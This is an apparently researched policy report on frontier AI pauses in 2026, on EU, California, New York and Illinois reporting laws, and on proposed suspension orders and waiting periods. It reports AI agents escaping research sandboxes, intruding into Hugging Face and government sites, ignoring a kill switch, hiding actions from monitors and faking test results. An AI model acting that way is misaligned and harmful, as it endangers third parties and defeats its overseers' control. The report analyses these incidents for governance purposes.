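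Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Triggers based on those audits would not have stopped the models' release, so a developer also needs triggers based on incidents. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour, including an exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

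On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training and internal use of its most capable models. This pause was broader than the two-week one in July, when much internal work could continue under new controls.

OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September, a few hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes two of them. Agents found developer keys for a Department of Education service, and other agents copied public information from the SEC and posted it elsewhere online. The SEC said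 that nobody had accessed non-public information, and the Department of Education found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

According to the newspaper report, the decision to halt development came just after these disclosures. However, OpenAI later said it had resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have started on 20 September. The escape that day is therefore a more likely cause than the disclosures.

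OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company itself judged whether it had met this condition, but it did run a demanding test in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own setup. OpenAI then repaired these weaknesses, tightened network access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

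OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but it does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, and the agents in July had spent days combining difficult steps. The test also helped other companies. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, whose maintainers released fixed versions after OpenAI told them about it.

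OpenAI's findings became public on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they found in a separate pilot review. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. An outside check before the restart would have made the release condition much stronger.

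On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had made a separate decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had cited good results on this point as a reason to release the original Astra. That announcement gave no pass mark, so it offered outsiders no standard for judging how badly the new model had failed or what would make it acceptable.

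### Days between incident and disclosure

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents begin running code on Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| 13 July | Attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by AI agents | 5 |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its own systems | 8 |
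| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had detected the attack earlier that week, but did not name the developer behind it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

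OpenAI (2026) published its first account quickly, one day after making the connection, but it made that connection nine days after the event. Hugging Face's customers would have waited longer for news if Hugging Face had not caught the attack itself. The delay would be one day under a reporting deadline that runs from the developer's discovery, and ten days under one that runs from the event.

The difference was much larger in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June and was discovered in August, and the government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Only 10 to 40 of those days came after the discovery, so most of the delay was probably a failure to notice the incident. A deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that part of the delay, and it gives the developer with the weakest monitoring the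 longest time before it must report. The case also shows why reviewing old records matters. By 23 October, OpenAI's review of its models' past activity had led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents.

Disclosure of the pauses varied just as much. OpenAI published its doubts about Astra within a day and the September pause within five days, but waited until mid-August to announce the two-week pause that followed the July intrusion. Customers may not need to know that a training run has stopped, but the information may help other developers find similar incidents of their own, as it did for Anthropic in July.

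### Cost, release dates and the speed of progress

OpenAI said that the new security work had come at "great cost" and delayed its frontier research, but it gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. Unlike the cost of a pause, this expense continues for as long as the monitoring does.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, brought in researchers from model training, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work. Axios reported these changes together with the August pauses, but Anthropic dates the effort to early April. Most teams had met their criteria by early summer. The changes were therefore mainly a response to Mythos and the company's growing use of agents, not to the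 incidents it disclosed in July.

Critics object that release schedules barely moved, and the available dates partly support them. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying it could not rule out the Critical level, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but its announcements in August and on 1 September gave no original launch date, so the length of the delay cannot be calculated from them.

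The pauses were also short compared with the pace of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by 14 points a year, or about half a point every two weeks. If the largest run was on hold from 20 July to 28 August, those 39 days correspond to about 1.5 points. Both figures are smaller than the typical error in a single model's score, and they overstate the pauses' effect because other research continued.

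Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports a more favourable view from Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. She saw the August pause as a positive sign and argued that pacing means giving a laboratory "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. On this view, a pause that leaves the release date unchanged is acceptable if the safeguards are ready. Axios added that market pressure would affect how long the companies were willing to wait. The escape of 20 September suggests that OpenAI had not allowed enough time in August, at least to secure its research network.

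None of these pauses followed a measured rate of improvement. In August, OpenAI cited "rapid progress in our internal research" as a reason its safety work was more urgent, but it gave no figure and did not say what rate would make it stop. Its framework's fivefold threshold for AI self-improvement was not a factor. The company was collecting some relevant data. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers how its AI systems drive research inside the company. Help Net Security reports that the agents' measured success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, although more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human help.

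In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down, first faster progress and then the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over computers across the internet. The two reasons are connected, because a known failure becomes more serious when a developer has less time before the next large gain. But Amodei did not propose a rate of progress that would force a halt, and he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

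A jump trigger might not have changed much at OpenAI that summer. Astra's gain on the Epoch index was close to the usual trend. Its much larger jump on ARC-AGI-3 became public on 3 September, the day the release began, so a trigger based on that benchmark would have helped only if OpenAI had run the test while Astra was still in training.

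## Reporting laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to announce most of their pauses in 2026. The EU's AI Act and three American state laws require large developers to report some things by a deadline, but none requires them to report a sudden capability gain in itself. The closest requirements are the EU's notice, which is due when a model reaches a certain size or matches the best existing models, and the states' quarterly report on the risks of models that a company uses internally.

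The table compares the rules for reporting incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Who must report | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | As California | As California |
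| What starts the clock | Awareness of a serious incident | Discovery of a critical safety incident | A determination, or a reasonable belief, that one has occurred | A reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
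| What the public sees | A list of models with systemic risk | Safety frameworks, reports at launch, anonymised yearly incident figures | As California, plus a list of registered developers | As New York, plus redacted audit reports |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York |

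### The EU's two-week notice

The AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold of 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice expected the rules to cover about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

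The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the condition, or once the provider knows that it will. Providers usually know first, which starts the two weeks. According to the Act's recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers reserve computing power well in advance and so can tell before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. If a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days at a constant rate, the run passes 10²⁵ on day 10. But the developer knew on the first day that it would, so the notice is due by day 14, when the model is 14% trained and nobody knows what it will be able to do.

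A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

Because the condition refers to capabilities as well as compute, the notice requirement could cover one kind of sudden gain. If better algorithms let a small developer match the best models with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the developer would have to notify the Commission. But the requirement applies when a model reaches a set level, and the leading developers' models are far above the compute threshold. Article 52 requires no second notice when a model the Commission already knows about gets much better.

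### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is a voluntary tool for meeting such obligations, so a company may choose another way to comply.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to run quick tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Each company chooses its own trigger points and can base them on time, training compute, stage of development or the computing power a model uses to produce its answers. Worrying results can lead to a fuller risk assessment. Companies must carry out that fuller assessment before putting a model on the market, and again when certain changes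 require them to update the model report, which describes the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office. A material change in capabilities requires an update if it undermines the company's earlier case that the risk was acceptable.

Unusually, the Code also requires signatories to forecast capability gains. A signatory sorts each serious risk into tiers and must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office receives the whole framework without redactions, which gives officials advance notice of expected capability gains. However, the signatory defines the tiers, and a large gain within one tier would not affect the forecast.

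Incidents have fixed deadlines:

- The initial report is due within 2 days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion of the model's involvement is enough.
- A serious cybersecurity breach must reach the AI Office within 5 days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.
- The longest deadline for an initial report is 15 days. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

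Serious incidents involve harm, such as damage to health, property or infrastructure, so a capability gain alone does not qualify. The deadlines are clearer than the criteria for which events do qualify. The law firm Latham & Watkins complains in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the Code leaves the reporting criteria open. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, but not the duty for general-purpose models.

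The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine. The Act is the only one of the four laws that expressly lets officials take a model off the market because of its risks, but no test result or rate of improvement obliges the Commission to use this power.

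### Critical safety incidents in the three states

New York and Illinois based their laws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging state template with nearly identical definitions and thresholds. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of their duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

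The three laws define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

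A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Deception by the model is the only kind of incident that can meet California's definition without any harm. A model that becomes much better at hacking but behaves well doesn't meet any part of the definition. The July intrusion into Hugging Face killed nobody, so it was probably reportable in California only if the agents had deceived OpenAI's monitors.

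The laws' reporting deadlines differ more than their definitions. Suppose that a developer first has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred on 3 May, and confirms it on 20 May. The developer must report it to Illinois by 6 May. The same deadline probably applies in New York, but the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from the developer's determination "or" from a reasonable belief, so a developer might argue that it had until 72 hours after confirmation, which is 23 May. California's deadline is 18 May if "discovering" an incident means having good reason to believe it occurred, and 4 June if it means confirming it.

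California, New York and Illinois all require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That authority can respond to the danger even if it knows nothing about AI.

### Summaries of internal risk

A state is most likely to learn of a capability gain through the rule on internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, but New York's office must agree to the change.

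This covers models that the public may never hear about, such as the unreleased "Model 2" that Anthropic described in August. But a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Each law requires the developer's framework to explain how it assesses internal risks, but none specifies how often the developer must assess them or which results should prompt a new assessment. The laws also don't define internal use. A company could reasonably say that testing a half-trained model is development, not use, although the July intrusion happened during a test.

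EU law has a similar gap. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A recital also excludes a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this covers a model that writes most of the code for the company's next commercial model. The two-week notice can be due long before release, but a developer with no plans to sell a model might argue that it does not have to give notice.

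California and New York lawmakers considered sudden capability gains. Both legislatures justified incident reporting partly by the government's need to monitor threats "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but an incident triggers the duty to report, and it may happen long after the gain or not at all.

### How New York's law changed

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill. The June 2025 text would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The deployment ban was a kind of pause trigger, but it was vague because the developer would have had to judge which risks were unreasonable.

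Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between technology industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It removes the original bill's bar on deployment and greatly reduces the penalties.

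The objection about vagueness had some merit, but lawmakers could have met it by naming a test and a threshold. New York's office could still do this under the final law, which lets it adopt rules requiring additional reports if they promote safety and transparency. For example, it could require notice when a model's score on a named test rises by a stated amount. A developer might challenge such a rule in court, but the rule would fit the law's stated purpose of monitoring advanced capabilities. California's emergency office has no comparable general power.

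### Audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

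The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may limit copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Auditors check whether the developer has followed the law's transparency rules and its own framework, not whether a model is dangerous. If the framework has no trigger for a sudden capability gain, an auditor can find full compliance in a year when capabilities jumped. An annual audit is also too slow to prompt a pause, although staff who expect an audit may follow the framework and keep records more carefully.

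### A doubling of cyber skill in training

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU's Code is training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It sends its quarterly summaries to the states on 29 February 2028. On 1 March, in a test halfway through training, the model solves 24 of 50 hacking exercises, twice as many as its predecessor. Nothing goes wrong. The company starts using the model internally on 15 March and releases it on 1 June.

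| Law | Effect of the test result on 1 March | When the authority is likely to learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No new two-week notice; perhaps a fuller assessment under the Code | By 1 June, in the model report |
| California SB 53 | No incident report | 29 May, if the company has assessed the risk of internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | No incident report | 29 May, on the same condition |
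| Illinois SB 315 | No incident report | 29 May, on the same condition; the auditor may see the result later |

The states could therefore wait 89 days for a summary of catastrophic risk, which need not include the test score. The public would wait 92 days, because the state laws let a developer publish its report on a new model when it releases the model. If the company kept the model for itself, the public might never learn of the gain.

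California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if no incident has occurred. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a catastrophic risk. New York's act contains no equivalent protection.

The three state laws create no trigger of their own, but they all penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. If that framework requires a pause when a model's cyber skill doubles, the laws can make that requirement enforceable.

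### One framework for the law and another for the company

That effect gives developers a reason to keep their most demanding promises out of the legal document. Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of doing this. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law while keeping its separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which he takes as evidence that it will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and a different one "for real".

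A company can keep its voluntary policy separate from the document the law requires without necessarily acting in bad faith. Its own policy might cover more than a law about deaths and billion-dollar losses, and it can revise a voluntary policy without creating new legal liability. But if Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress appears only in its voluntary policy, California cannot penalise the company simply for ignoring that threshold.

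California law also applies to what developers say about their voluntary policies. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company could break this rule by claiming to follow a voluntary threshold while secretly ignoring it, but not by openly dropping the threshold. If the threshold were in its legally required framework, however, the company would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

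### Enforcement so far

New York's and Illinois's reporting duties begin on 1 January 2027, so in 2026 only California and the EU could enforce theirs. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The law keeps incident reports out of the public record, and the state's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027. Until it appears, outsiders cannot tell how many reports companies have filed, if any. The summary will contain only anonymised and combined figures, so it may not show whether a particular company reported on time. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

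The public filings are easier to check. Large developers must publish their frameworks and, when they release a model, summaries of their risk assessments and any outside testing. A system card can serve as the release report, so the law requires what was already common practice.

The state penalties are small for the largest companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine on a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion. The state penalties also apply only to large developers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must still report a critical safety incident, but these laws set no civil penalty for failing to.

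### Cost and trade secrets

Companies face overlapping rules as well as the direct cost of compliance. Pozza, Scott and White argue that New York's 72-hour deadline adds another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace differing state laws with federal legislation. Latham & Watkins similarly warns that the EU's Code may conflict with companies' existing procedures.

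Differences between state laws are less of a problem for incident reports than the patchwork objection suggests, because California, New York and Illinois define incidents in the same way. A company can prepare one report and send it to all three by the earliest deadline. Each state also allows a company to follow a federal reporting standard instead, if the state has recognised one as at least substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include comparable audits.

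The cost falls mainly on companies that can afford it, because of the revenue threshold. Large developers will also pay fees to fund the offices that supervise them. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents New York's office as one of the act's advantages over California's law. A capability trigger would add little to testing costs, since these companies already test their models during development. It would cost more if many small gains set it off and each required a formal report.

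Developers also worry that reports could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. The state laws let them redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows how such rules can limit what outside readers learn.

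Illinois also keeps some of this information from the regulator, because developers only have to give the state the redacted version of their audit reports. The Attorney General, who can seek penalties, may not see all the evidence available to the auditor, who cannot penalise the company. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office receives the company's full framework and must keep it confidential. A state could handle reports of sudden capability gains in the same way, giving officials the test scores and the public a shorter notice.

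## Proposals for suspension orders, waiting periods and shared thresholds

Reporting laws require developers to tell officials about some dangers but leave most decisions about pausing to the developers. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress and developers proposed stronger measures. Suspension orders would let the government stop a dangerous model, and waiting periods would delay developers' use of a new model to build its successors. Under shared thresholds, every developer would stop at the same level of capability until its safeguards were good enough.

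| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | An incident, such as a model resisting shutdown | The Secretary of Homeland Security | No limit | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Imminent risk of a catastrophe | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | None reported | None reported |
| Amodei's waiting period, November | A new model with "significantly greater capabilities" | Congress sets the wait; an agency can extend it | 60 to 90 days at first | The time runs out |
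| Anthropic's own waiting period, November | A new model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | 14 days | The time runs out |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds, November | A model about to pass an agreed capability level | Not specified | Until the developer meets the condition | Proof of sufficient safeguards, starting with monitoring |
| Sanders-Casar bill | "Superintelligent" AI | Congress | Permanent | None |

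### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers an AI system if its development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

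Such a company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Such controls can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch" and bypassed several fail-safes before someone stopped it manually.

Following an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials could start by limiting access, cutting the model's computing power or disabling one capability, before ordering a suspension or full shutdown. For example, if the problem arose only when the model could run code, the company could turn off that tool and leave the chatbot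 running.

Lieu argues that Washington lacked such options in June, when it stopped Fable 5 with export controls, a trade tool never designed for AI emergencies. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote. According to his office's summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, the bill would establish the graduated response. But under the bill's text, the Secretary need only consider requiring companies to prepare for graduated measures, although every order must be proportionate to the incident.

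The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a model had done one of these things outside structured testing:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hidden a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by gaining access to its own weights
- acted in an unintended way that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage

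Most of these events would count as incidents even if they harmed no one, and the category for unintended goals is extremely broad. A coding agent that fakes a test result to make its work look finished is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, and current models sometimes do this. Read literally, the bill would let the Secretary find an incident at almost any large developer. The Secretary would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year but could not narrow the definition of an incident.

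The bill may still not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during a test involving an unreleased OpenAI model. Lieu could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment once they were running code on another company's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. A sudden capability gain, however large, would also not justify an order until an incident followed.

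An order would have no time limit, and the bill doesn't specify what a company must show to have it lifted. Requiring each order to state the repair or test that would end it would fix much of this problem. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

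The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in about $184 million a day, so a company of that size might lose less money by paying the fine than by shutting down completely. The Attorney General could also sue, which would be a stronger deterrent.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The version on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the sponsors had drafted it before either disclosure.

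Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a better objection in the same article. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports his view, since it lasted two days and OpenAI needed nine days to connect it to its own agents. An order would be more useful for keeping a model switched off after an incident. Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal minimum and stop there. Almost any safety standard carries that risk, which is mainly a reason to write this one well.

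On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will be in a stronger position to try again, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November and their party will control the House from January.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico disclosed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill of its own. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model's release or deployment only if the danger met three tests:

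imminent and foreseeable danger **and** (biological weapon **or** cyberattack **or** loss of control) **and** (more than 50 people killed or severely injured **or** more than $1 billion of damage)

Meeting either measure of harm is enough, and deaths and severe injuries count together. A cyberattack that would kill 20 people and severely injure 35 would qualify even if it cost very little. An attack that would severely injure 40 people and cost $900 million would not qualify, because it falls short on both.

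These figures are much higher than Lieu's 10 deaths or $100 million, but Lieu's describe harm that has already happened, while a judge could act under Anthropic's draft before anyone was hurt. The draft's figures are also common in American proposals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that current American bills define catastrophic risk by more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion of damage. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give the government emergency powers at a similar level. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that the Act's drafters probably set the thresholds as low as they thought they could get away with.

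Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could stop a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own authority.

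The judge would protect companies from orders like the June directive against Fable 5, which the draft would probably have prevented unless a court decided that an export restriction was not a suspension. Judges can also act quickly in an emergency.

The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle to acting on a sudden capability gain. If a new model solved twice as many hacking exercises as its predecessor, an evaluator might reasonably think that it would help someone cause a billion dollars of damage within a year, but a judge could still find that no attack was about to happen. The evaluator would have to wait for more specific evidence while the model stayed on sale. A rule for capability gains would need to be based on how likely the harm is over the period when people will be using the model.

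An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company's draft AI safety bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The company would not comment on how widely it had shared the draft or how lawmakers had received it. It says the bill follows its *Advanced AI Framework* of June, which called for tests, outside evaluators and regular disclosure of risks and incidents.

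The draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Six weeks later, Amodei argued in his essay that any federal law should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. The two positions are hard to reconcile, although "mainly" and "most" allow for exceptions. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have barred states from adding duties on the same subjects, but an outline Trahan published on 19 November would keep state laws that offer more protection. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks.

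### Waiting periods for AI that improves AI

Both suspension bills deal with models that have done harm or are about to. Amodei's essay of 30 November also addresses how quickly one model can help build the next. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises the essay's five principles for legislation. Under these principles, developers would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and official or licensed testers would examine it. The government could use a defined administrative process to block internal training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.

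The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei describes a spectrum from models that write routine code to models that build their own successors without human involvement or understanding, which he thinks is not yet possible but may be soon. To draw a line between these extremes, he suggests a waiting period during which a much more capable new model could not be used to help improve future frontier models (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

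Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The comparison is apt because a fixed wait slows a fast process more than a slow one. Suppose a company needs *T* days to build each new model with help from the last one, and the law adds a wait of *W* days. Then

pace with the wait ÷ pace without it = *T* ÷ (*T* + *W*)

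| Days to build the next model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 93% of the old pace | 75% | 67% |
| 60 | 81% | 50% | 40% |
| 15 | 52% | 20% | 14% |

If a model took six months to develop, a 14-day wait would hardly matter. If AI cut that time to 15 days, the same wait would nearly halve the pace. A company could build at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait, however fast the research became. The real slowdown would be smaller than in the table, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait.

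The scope of the waiting period depends on how "significantly" is defined. If it meant twice the typical error in comparing two models on Epoch's index, the wait would apply only to gains of at least about 5.6 points, which take nearly five months at the recent pace. A developer could release several smaller improvements in that time without waiting. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait would prevent this.

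Anthropic has adopted a version of this as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. Safety research is exempt. The exemption makes sense, since staff need to study the model, but safety research overlaps with capabilities research. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful for building its successor.

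The 14-day rule also covers only capabilities research. Staff could still give a new model other work inside the company, where early versions of Mythos caused incidents after a 24-hour review. Amodei described broader restrictions in the same essay. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. According to Freedom Bunker, the release pause will last until the company is better at flagging misuse, but the article does not say how much better.

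### Whether the wait is long enough

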